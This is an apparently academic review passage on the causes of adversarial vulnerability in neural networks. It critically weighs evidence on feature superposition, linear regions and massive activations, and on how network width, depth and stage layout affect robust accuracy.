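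This result follows almost directly from the set-up. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, whereas the attacker's budget is 10% of the average input norm, which comes mostly from the strong features. At these settings the budget is roughly 1, enough to erase or reverse any weak feature. Representing the weak features therefore does little to lower the loss when a model is trained against this attacker. The experiment shows one way in which robustness can reduce superposition, but not whether image classifiers lose features for the same reason.

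### A classifier whose correct answer is always known

These toy models reconstruct their inputs, while most research on adversarial examples concerns classification. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a classification task in which each class has its own group of input values, and the correct label is the class whose group has the largest total. They could therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and exclude any perturbation that had changed it.

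Their model compresses the input to h = Ex, a list of m numbers, and gives each class c the logit w_c·h. To change the prediction from class a to class b, an attacker has to raise the gap between their logits, which changes by

$$(w_b-w_a)^{\top}E\,\delta$$

For a fixed L2 budget, the change in the logit difference, (w_b − w_a)ᵀEδ, is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(w_b − w_a). In the trained models, each class's inputs entered h along nearly the same direction as its logit vector w_c. The best attack therefore changes the inputs of a third class c in proportion to w_c·(w_b − w_a). This product is zero if all the class vectors are at right angles, so the attack changes only the inputs of a and b, but if the vectors overlap, the attack also changes the inputs of unrelated classes.

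PGD found almost exactly these perturbations. The cosine similarity between its attacks and those the formula predicts, which would be 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because the gradient of a logit gap in a linear model points in the formula's direction whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone does not show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

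Experiments that varied the overlap are more informative. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the model as many dimensions as classes, the learned class vectors were at right angles to each other and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attacker can make that model predict class b only by giving b the larger total, which makes b the correct answer.

They also kept the width at two dimensions and raised the number of classes from two to eight, which reduced robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%. Having more classes gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for, but this can't be the only reason, because a model with ten classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 31.0% for a model with six classes in two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient, but not necessary, to cause adversarial vulnerability.

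Two models with the same amount of compression can be vulnerable to different attacks. Suppose two classes have perpendicular vectors in a plane, and a third class's vector lies halfway between them. Moving from the first class's vector to the second's leaves the third class's logit unchanged. If the third vector instead points halfway between the first vector and the opposite of the second, the same move strongly lowers the third class's logit. Both models fit three classes into two dimensions, but the best attack uses the third class's inputs in only one of them.

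### Why attacks transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that somebody trained separately. The formula for the best attack suggests why. Suppose a second model has the same arrangement of directions, but rotated, so that E becomes QE and each w_c becomes Qw_c, where QᵀQ = I. Its best attack is then

$$(QE)^{\top}(Qw_b-Qw_a)=E^{\top}(w_b-w_a)$$

which is the same perturbation as before. Two models can therefore share their weaknesses even if their individual neurons respond to different things.

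Stevinson and colleagues propose that separately trained models arrange their features alike because of correlations in the data, since a model makes fewer errors if it keeps features that often occur together from interfering. They tested this by training models from different random starting points on three kinds of data, with seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, the models arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations placed all the classes in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

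Image classifiers trained on the same photographs are also exposed to the same correlations, so the same mechanism could explain transfer between them. The experiment does not show how much of that transfer the mechanism explains.

### Overlapping classes in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the logits. For each successful attack, they used the class vectors to predict its effects on the classes other than the original and the new one, and compared these predictions with the actual effects. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

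Weight decay, a common design parameter, had a similar effect without any narrow layer. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in the final representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Heavier weight decay can thus leave a network with much less usable width than its architecture provides.

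These correlations describe the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Success rates in the same type of network give the hypothesis little support. Widening the narrow layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that a general lack of capacity does not explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise rose from 50.2% to 77.2% over the same range. But the result also means that removing most of the overlap between classes in the last layer barely protected the network. Widening the last layer need not reduce the overlap between features in earlier layers, so that overlap might still matter. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge that an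 attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and that superposition may be a secondary cause in some networks.

### Superposition in ResNet-18

Researchers do not know in advance which features earlier layers represent, so two groups have used SAEs to estimate how adversarial training changes superposition in those layers. Both studied ResNet-18 but reached different conclusions.

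Gorton and Lewis used versions of the network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Whether the SAEs were limited to 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries at a time, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks had less superposition, because a layer that packs in more features should be harder for an SAE to reconstruct.

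Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so this experiment tests only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the reconstruction error, but one possibility is that adversarial training made the activations vary along fewer dimensions. An SAE could then reconstruct them more easily even if none of the features had overlapped before.

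In a second experiment, Gorton and Lewis compared the SAE entries activated by clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active entries rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD. They would expect this increase if attacks activate many interfering features. However, an SAE trained on ordinary images may also need many entries to approximate an unfamiliar activation, whatever its cause. An attack with a single gradient step activated only 128 entries in that stage.

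Bereska and colleagues measured superposition in another way. They first calculate p_i, the share of the SAE's total activation that comes from entry i over a large set of inputs. They then compute

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad F=e^{H(p)},\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

where N is the number of neurons in the layer. F is the effective number of features. If four entries have equal shares, F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, and Bereska and colleagues count any value above 1 as superposition. On toy models with known features, their SAE-based estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated from the weights.

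They tested three hypotheses. The first was that adversarial training always reduces superposition, as the superposition-vulnerability hypothesis seems to predict. The second was that harder tasks shift the effect of adversarial training toward fewer features, and the third was that larger networks shift it toward more features. They trained networks of several sizes on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, using between two and ten classes and several strengths of adversarial training.

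The results contradicted the first hypothesis and supported the other two. Adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice the baseline on two-class tasks, but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, especially in early layers. Networks with only eight hidden units or filters lost features on every task, while the largest single-layer networks gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while others have to discard some. They could not explain why, in some networks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the baseline.

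In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features by up to 50% in early layers but raised it to as much as four times the baseline in late ones. The increase in late layers disappeared when the network was a quarter of its normal width. Across four widths, from a quarter of normal to double, wider networks gained more features from adversarial training.

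### Why the two measurements can disagree

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| Measurement | SAE reconstruction error with a fixed number of active entries | Effective number of features, from how evenly the SAE uses its entries |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | Fewer features in early layers, more in late layers |
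| Conclusion about superposition | It falls | It falls or rises, depending on the layer, task and width |

The studies used different images and training budgets, which could explain some of the disagreement. But the two measurements could also rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. For example, one layer might represent 1,000 features and activate one at a time. An SAE with enough entries can reconstruct it almost perfectly using eight active entries, while F is about 1,000. Another layer of the same width might represent only 50 features but activate 40 at a time. Eight active entries would reconstruct it poorly, while F is about 50. The first layer appears to have less superposition by reconstruction error but far more by F.

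Neither study directly measured how much the features overlap, the quantity used in the derivation. F also has a weakness as a measure of vulnerability. Features that are rarely active hardly change it, but an attacker can still activate them and use their interference. Bereska and colleagues give the example of an SAE with 1,000 interpretable features but an F of only 50.

Gorton and Lewis standardized each network's activations before training an SAE, but Bereska and colleagues list no such step in their SAE settings, and they applied the same sparsity penalty to every network. A fixed penalty removes more weak features from a network with small activations than from one with large activations. If adversarial training changes the scale of a layer's activations, it could therefore change F without changing the features. Applying both measurements to the same networks, with the same scaling,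 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

### The experiment that would test the hypothesis

In their September 2026 review, Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established whether this is why deep networks in general are vulnerable. The explanation assumes that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is uncertain for many layers. Shi and colleagues found no trained network in which researchers had shown this for any layer using a specified list of features.

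A better measure of superposition would help, but it could not show whether superposition causes vulnerability while adversarial training remains the only intervention on real networks. Adversarial training changes many things at once, so a change in superposition may accompany robustness without causing it. Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features can increase during adversarial training, which is evidence against the claim that robustness always requires fewer features. The features could still have become safer because their overlaps shrank or changed direction.

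Shi and colleagues point out that no one has tested whether reducing overlap without changing a network's capacity makes the network more robust while it still performs its task well. They found no method that reduces superposition while preserving a network's capability. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying activation functions that discourage superposition. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which studies language models, reports that reducing interference made it easier to change one feature without affecting others. It proposes testing whether bringing features closer to right angles with one another also makes a model less vulnerable to attack.

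Researchers could train pairs of ResNet-18 networks with the same width, data and training time, adding a penalty on overlapping features to one network in each pair. They would need to check that the penalty reduced overlap throughout the network, not just in the last layer, and left accuracy on clean images about the same. They should measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, in case the penalty causes gradient masking.

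If superposition is the main cause, the networks with less overlap should be substantially more robust, even without adversarial training. If overlap falls sharply in every layer and robust accuracy hardly changes, something else must be the main cause, at least for that architecture. If robustness rises, the penalty might have caused this by lowering the Lipschitz constant rather than by reducing overlap. A third network with an equally low Lipschitz constant but the original amount of overlap would serve as a control and help to separate the two explanations.

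## Linear regions and very large activations

Another proposed cause of vulnerability concerns how often the network's function changes slope close to an image. Researchers can estimate this directly from the weights, without knowing the network's features.

### How a ReLU network divides its input space

A ReLU neuron computes w·z + b from its input z and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive output, the whole network computes a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. The boundaries where neurons switch divide the input space into linear regions, each with a fixed slope.

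For example, the function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has boundaries at x = 0 and x = 1. Its slope is 0 when x is below 0, 1 when x is between 0 and 1, and −1 when x is above 1. An image network has too many regions to list, but a program called SplineCam can draw them exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space.

If an image lies well inside a large linear region, small perturbations change the logits linearly. The network may still be vulnerable, because the slope in that region may be steep. A purely linear classifier has no boundaries between linear regions, yet small perturbations can fool it. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 in the gap between two logits. An L∞ budget of 8/255 then lets an attacker change the gap by up to 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8.

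### Counting boundaries near an image

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, measure local complexity, which is roughly the number of neuron boundaries that cross a small neighbourhood of a data point. They choose P random orthogonal directions and step a distance r from an image both ways along each, which gives 2P points. They pass these points through the network and, at each layer, count the neurons whose w·z + b is positive at some of the points and negative at others, since the boundary of such a neuron must run between them. Local complexity is the total over all layers, and they average it over about 1,000 images.

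Their usual settings are P = 25 and r = 0.005. Each layer distorts the neighbourhood, and for larger r the distortion grows almost exponentially with depth, so the count is reliable only when r is small. In a small network, the count rose and fell during training much as the exact number of regions from SplineCam did. However, the neighbourhood is much smaller than the space open to an attacker. On CIFAR-10, the usual L∞ budget allows a perturbation with an L2 length about 350 times r.

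Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, use a closely related definition to connect the number of boundaries with the slope. They prove that, for a ReLU network with one output, the average gradient size over the data is at most a multiple of the local complexity, apart from correction terms that are usually small. Fewer boundaries therefore tend to mean gentler slopes. The multiple grows with the Lipschitz constants of the later layers, so the bound is weak when those layers are steep. The bound also limits only the average slope, so an attacker may still find inputs where the slope is steep.

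### Robustness that appears late in training

Humayun and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images long after the training error had reached almost zero. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist PGD after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack was almost as high as its accuracy on clean images. They call this delayed robustness, by analogy with "grokking", in which accuracy on test data improves long after a network has fitted its training data. They found it in several image classifiers and in a small language model.

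Local complexity usually fell at first, rose until the network had fitted the training data, and then fell again. Robustness appeared during the second fall. SplineCam showed that region boundaries were moving away from the training images and collecting near the decision boundary, a process Humayun and colleagues call region migration. In one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of equal area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Humayun and colleagues do not know why the region boundaries move, or why they move so late.

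The ResNet-18 result is surprisingly good. The smallest budget listed, 0.03, is close to 8/255, and the best model on RobustBench at 8/255 still loses about 18 points of accuracy under attack. If an ordinary network lost almost nothing, it would have closed a gap that remains after years of work on adversarial training.

Gradient masking may explain part of the late gain in robustness. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, so very long training can make a network so confident that its gradient rounds to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this effect in classifiers for voting ballots. The PGD attack was also fairly weak. On most datasets it took ten steps of 0.0156, so an attack starting from the original image could move at most 0.156, less than the largest budget of 0.20. But Humayun and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack rose in a case where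 the rise in test accuracy was also delayed. The late gain is therefore probably real, but its size at ordinary budgets is uncertain.

### A few activations that grow very large

A few activations in a large language model can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, called these massive activations and found that they stay nearly constant whatever the input. By the usual definition, a model has massive activations if its largest activation exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median (*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, 2025).

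Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these activations cause region migration. They tracked the three largest activations during training in small fully connected networks, ResNet-18, vision transformers and language models. In each case, the activations grew as local complexity fell and robust accuracy rose. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry a large value from one layer to the next. Without them, large activations still appeared in the first layer of an MNIST network but faded in later layers.

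Their explanation starts from the distance between a layer's input x and the boundary of neuron i:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal{H}_i)=\frac{|w_i\cdot x+b_i|}{\|w_i\|}$$

Suppose one entry of x, x_k, is very large. Unless the neuron gives it almost no weight, the product w_i·x is also large, and x is far from the boundary. Proposition 3.1 makes this precise. Let η be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose that all the other entries of x together have a length below η|x_k|. If the neuron's weight on entry k is more than η times the length of its other weights, then x is more than δ from the boundary whenever

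$$|x_k|>\frac{\delta\|w_i\|+|b_i|}{|w_{i,k}|-\eta\|w_{i,-k}\|}$$

where w_{i,−k} is the neuron's weight vector with entry k set to zero. For example, take a neuron with a weight of 0.6 on the large entry, other weights of length 0.8 and no constant. If η = 0.1, an activation of 100 puts x at least 52 from the boundary.

The condition on the weights is demanding because it has to hold for every neuron in the layer. If a layer had 200 inputs and random Gaussian weights, about 11% of its neurons would fail the condition even with η = 0.01, though fewer may fail after training. Fahradyan and colleagues extend the result to a whole network, but the required activation can then grow exponentially with depth. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the network is linear near the image, so the predicted label could still change there.

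The theorem also leaves out attention and normalization layers, which transformers use. In most modern language models, a normalization layer rescales each token's values before they enter the next block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, show that no rescaled value can exceed √d, where d is the number of values per token, however large the original activation was. In these models, unlike in the theorem, a growing activation therefore cannot push the next block's input ever further from the boundaries.

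### Setting the large activations to zero

Fahradyan and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause region migration by setting the largest ones to zero in trained networks. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured accuracy on clean inputs, local complexity, and consistency (the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct).

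| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (vision transformer) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | Top 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Top 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M (language model) | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
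| | Top 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

The effect was largest in the small GPT, where zeroing the top four activations reduced consistency from 59.38% to 1.95%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57.30%. Zeroing the top four also nearly quadrupled local complexity. In the other two networks, consistency also fell sharply, but local complexity rose by only about 30%.

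These networks clearly depend on their largest activations, but it is less clear that their robustness in particular does, because accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from 63.48% to 25.98% in the GPT. A badly damaged network may change its predictions easily for reasons unrelated to linear regions. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, the 2024 work on massive activations found that setting these activations to zero severely degraded language models, while replacing them with their average values made almost no difference. The activations act as constants that the rest of the network relies on.

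Normalization layers could worsen the damage from setting a very large activation to zero. Suppose a token has 99 values of size 1 and one of 1,000. A normalization layer divides them all by their root mean square, about 100, so the small values become 0.01. If the large value is set to zero, the root mean square falls to about 1, and the small values come out about 100 times larger than the next block received in training. This rescaling alone could ruin predictions and move the input across many boundaries between linear regions.

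The random activations are also a poor control, since most are small and setting them to zero barely changes the representation. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, show that a better control can change the conclusion. They enlarged the massive activation in a small language model and resumed training, which removed 73% of the resulting excess in the token's overall scale. When they enlarged a small random activation instead, training pulled it back by only about 20%, so the massive one seemed special. But when they enlarged the 16 largest activations together, changing the overall scale by the same amount, training removed 71% of the excess, so the correction depended on the overall scale rather than on the massive activation itself.

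A fairer test would avoid damaging a trained network by comparing networks that never developed massive activations with otherwise similar ones that did. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained language models with seven billion parameters and found that an extra normalization step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved text prediction. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that adding gates to the attention layers also suppresses massive activations in Pythia-410M. If massive activations cause robustness, models with these changes should have higher local complexity and resist attacks less well than their ordinary counterparts.

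### Very small budgets

Fahradyan and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which makes gradient masking less likely, but their perturbation budgets were very small. For ResNet-18 and both vision transformers, ε was 0.0025. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 0.64 of the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store, and the usual budget of 8/255 is more than 12 times as large. In the language models, they perturbed the lists of numbers that represent tokens, with budgets of 0.01 for the GPT and 0.001 for Pythia 160M. An attacker who can only type text cannot make changes like these.

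At the usual budget, massive activations do not seem to give much protection. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, attacked DINOv2, a family of vision transformers whose larger members have massive activations. The large version's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 85.5% on clean photographs to 1.8% under AutoAttack.

Pulfer and colleagues suspect that attackers can exploit massive activations. In the examples they show, attacks made the largest activations much smaller in DINOv2 and another model, but slightly larger in a third. The decreases fit the zeroing experiment, since shrinking an activation that the network relies on may do similar damage. Massive activations could therefore help against tiny perturbations but make the network more vulnerable to larger ones.

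### Batch normalization and weight decay

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's w·z using its mean μ and standard deviation σ over a batch of images. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a ResNet-18 and a simpler image network, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. Fahradyan and colleagues therefore left it out of their ResNet-18.

The formula for batch normalization suggests why it has this effect. A neuron computes γ(w·z − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of w·z over the batch, and γ and β are learned. If β is zero, the boundary lies where w·z equals μ, so it passes through the middle of the data. A massive activation that adds the same amount to w·z for every image also adds that amount to μ, so the subtraction cancels it. Layer normalization, which rescales the values within each token or image, has no such step, and delayed robustness still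 appeared in transformers that used it.

Anyone who wants delayed robustness therefore has a reason to avoid batch normalization, although it also affects robustness in other ways. The result also limits how much region migration can explain, because nearly all high-performing networks use batch normalization, as Humayun and colleagues note. In a ResNet-18 trained with batch normalization on ImageNet, local complexity kept rising and the boundaries showed no sign of moving away from the data.

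The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Stronger decay makes massive activations smaller. In the seven-billion-parameter models, removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak activation is roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling λ roughly halves the peak. If massive activations make networks robust, stronger weight decay should make them less robust.

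Patel and Montúfar found that stronger weight decay usually goes with lower local complexity, which should make a network more robust. Humayun and colleagues found that stronger decay delayed robustness on MNIST, while on CIFAR-10 it sometimes hastened region migration and sometimes delayed it. These findings are partly compatible, since decay could reduce the number of boundaries near the data and also delay their final move away from it. They do not support a simple rule about how much weight decay to use for robustness.

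## Network size: width, depth and scale

Researchers have long expected larger networks to be more robust, because classifying every allowed perturbation of an image correctly is harder than classifying the image alone and should need a more flexible function. Early results fitted this expectation. Huang, Wang and colleagues note that in earlier studies, replacing a ResNet with a WideResNet, which has many more filters per layer, added three to five points of robust accuracy. Theoretical results for simpler models are mixed. According to the law of robustness, fitting noisy data smoothly takes many extra parameters, but extra parameters can do harm in models in which only the last layer is trained.

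### A search over 125 depths

Huang, Wang and colleagues tested the belief on 125 variants of WideResNet-34-10, with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of its three stages. They trained each variant against 10-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and measured its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, both with a budget of 8/255.

The number of weights predicted little about robustness. Networks with about 20 million weights differed by about six points, depending on where their blocks were, and some networks with more than 80 million were less robust than some with 20 million. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third (9-7-1). It has 22 million weights, about half as many as the standard 5-5-5 network, which ranked 45th.

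The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. If the depth of that stage made no difference, this would happen by chance about 1% of the time. In a second test, Huang, Wang and colleagues started from 5-5-5 and changed one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

The result is weaker evidence against large networks than it looks, because most of the weights are in the last stage. Each layer in a block has 3 × 3 × (filters in) × (filters out) weights, so a typical block has about 0.46 million weights in the first stage, with 160 filters, and 7.4 million in the last, with 640. By this arithmetic, every network above 80 million weights has nine blocks in its last stage. The largest networks therefore differ from smaller ones mostly in the depth of their last stage,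 so comparing them can't show that size itself does harm.

The number of weights also poorly predicts how much computation a network needs. A block needs about the same computation in every stage, because the early stages have fewer filters but apply them at more positions in the image. The 9-7-1 network has half the weights of the standard network but needs about 14% more computation, because it has 17 blocks instead of 15.

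Width had a similar effect. Cutting the last stage to 40% of its normal width gave about the same robustness as 9-7-1, with only 17 million weights. Cutting it to 20% was worse, and removing the stage altogether left the network about two points less robust than the standard one. Huang, Wang and colleagues then kept the 40% proportion and scaled the whole network:

| Weights (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
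|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Larger networks were more robust when their proportions were held fixed, but the gains shrank quickly. Going from 4 million weights to 68 million added only 1.3 points.

The benefit of a narrow last stage is also smaller under AutoAttack. The 68-million-weight network beat an ordinary WideResNet with about as many weights by 2.3 points under 20-step PGD, but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack (50.0% against 49.2%). With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between predictions on clean and perturbed images, the gain under AutoAttack was 1.6 points. These scores come from the best checkpoint in each training run. The ordinary network lost 3.1 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, so the choice of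 when to stop mattered more than this change of architecture.

### Why the Lipschitz bound does not explain the result

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain their findings as a trade-off. A network needs enough capacity to fit perturbed images, but extra width and depth raise its Lipschitz constant. Their theorem concerns a network of n layers in which layer j outputs h_j numbers and its weights are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ_j:

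$$\mathbb{E}[L(f)] \;\le\; \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

The proof uses the fact that a layer can stretch a change in its input by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. A ReLU never stretches the change further, so the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of these values. For a matrix of independent Gaussian weights, the expected largest singular value is at most (√h_{j−1} + √h_j)σ_j. Doubling every h in a 10-layer network multiplies each factor by √2 and the bound by 32.

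That calculation keeps σ_j fixed as the layers get wider, which is not how people usually build networks. A common way to initialize a ReLU layer sets σ_j to √(2/h_{j−1}), so that wider layers start with smaller weights. If all layers have the same width, each factor is then 2√2, whatever that width is. The bound therefore grows with depth but not with width, and for ten layers it is about 33,000.

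Training also makes the weights depend on one another. Huang, Wang and colleagues plot the weights of three layers from a trained network to check that they look Gaussian, but the plot can't show how the weights are arranged, which affects the singular values. For example, a 640 × 640 matrix of independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ has a largest singular value of about 2σ√640, or 51σ. If every row were instead a copy of a single Gaussian row, with the signs flipped in half the copies, a plot of the weights would look much the same, but the largest singular value would be about 640σ. The theorem also leaves out batch normalization, which a WideResNet uses throughout.

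Even taken at face value, the bound does not explain why robustness rose only when the last stage shrank. All three stages have the same number of layers, so narrowing any one of them by the same proportion lowers the bound by about the same factor.

Huang, Wang and colleagues also measured a Lipschitz constant in trained networks. They used PGD to find a perturbation of each test image, divided the change in the output by the change in the input, and averaged the results. Shrinking the last stage lowered this average and made predictions more stable. Narrowing the first stage lowered it for that stage's blocks but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered it for the whole network but did not improve robustness. A lower Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough for robustness. This is consistent with their trade-off, since narrowing an early stage also removes useful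 capacity. But they did not measure capacity separately, so the trade-off could fit almost any result. They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, but this is a conjecture.

### Later searches: RobustResNet and RobArch

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran a larger search on CIFAR-10, with 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths. They found no substantial correlation between robust accuracy and either depth or width, but the distribution of depth and width across stages again mattered. The best networks had roughly twice as many blocks in each of the first two stages as in the last, and widths in the proportions 2 : 2.5 : 1.

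They then held the amount of computation fixed and traded width for depth. Robustness rose as networks became deeper and narrower, peaked when the number of blocks was 70% of the sum of blocks and width factors, and then fell sharply. (A width factor of 1 means 16 filters in the first stage, 32 in the second and 64 in the third.) Their smallest design has 14, 14 and 7 blocks in the three stages, with width factors of 5, 7 and 3, so the share is 35/50. In WideResNet-70-16, the largest standard network they tested, it is about 41%. The 70% figure depends on these units of depth and width, so it is a design rule only for this family of networks.

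Huang, Lu and colleagues also redesigned the blocks and called the resulting family RobustResNet. Its smallest member has 19 million weights and a robust accuracy of 54.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 52.8% for WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights and needs about eight times as much computation. Within each family, increasing the number of weights about sevenfold added only 1.1 points to the robust accuracy of the standard networks and 1.9 to that of the RobustResNets.

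Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected in *RobArch* that earlier studies had let the number of weights vary, so a component's apparent benefit could have come from added capacity. They trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet and kept most of them near the 26 million weights of ResNet-50, a standard network with four stages. Changing the number of blocks in each stage from 3-4-6-3 to 5-8-13-1, and narrowing the network to compensate, raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 from 30.4% to 33.3%.

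| | Huang, Wang and colleagues | Huang, Lu and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in the main search | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Held fixed when trading depth for width | Nothing | Computation | Number of weights |
| Best distribution of blocks | 9-7-1 | 2 : 2 : 1 | 5-8-13-1 |
| Depth or width | No gain from combining the best depths and widths | Deep and narrow, up to a limit | Deep and narrow, up to a limit |
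| Squeeze-and-excitation | Not tested | Lowers robustness unless modified | Raises robustness |

The three studies agree about the last stage even though they used two image datasets and held different quantities fixed, so their advice on it is the most dependable in the group. They disagree about the earlier stages. On CIFAR-10, the first two stages should be about equally deep, while on ImageNet, depth should increase until the last stage and then drop.

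Two studies found conflicting effects of squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that strengthens or weakens each filter's output depending on the image. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it lowered robustness unless they added a connection that bypassed it. Peng and colleagues found that it improved robustness even when they narrowed the network to offset the module's extra weights, so added capacity does not explain their result. The studies used different images, base networks and training, and neither shows which of these differences matters.

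The limit on depth in *RobArch* may also come from the training. To save time, Peng and colleagues trained their trial networks against single-step gradient attacks, a method that can suddenly destroy a network's robustness, and they kept adding depth until this happened. The best depth for that method may not be the best for training against a stronger attack. They did retrain their final designs against a stronger attack, and these reached 44.1%, 46.3% and 48.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with 26, 46 and 104 million weights. Quadrupling the size added nearly five points, more than size added on CIFAR-10.

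### When every network is adversarially trained

All three studies compare adversarially trained networks. An architecture can do well in such a comparison either because it tends to learn robust functions or because it responds well to adversarial training. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) argue that these comparisons hide the contribution of architecture, and they searched for robust designs using only ordinary training.

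Valentim and colleagues' program starts from a known network, makes random changes to it, trains each variant for up to 30 minutes and keeps the best. The score combines accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with accuracy under a one-step gradient attack. They chose this weak attack because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy under attack to zero, leaving nothing to select on.

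After longer ordinary training, the winning network kept 47.9% of its correct predictions under the one-step attack, compared with 39.7% for NSGA-Net, the network the search started from. Under 20-step PGD it kept 0.13%. The network resisted a single large step, an effect gradient masking can produce, but its decision boundary was still well within the attack's perturbation limit. Valentim and colleagues acknowledge that calling this network robust would be misleading.

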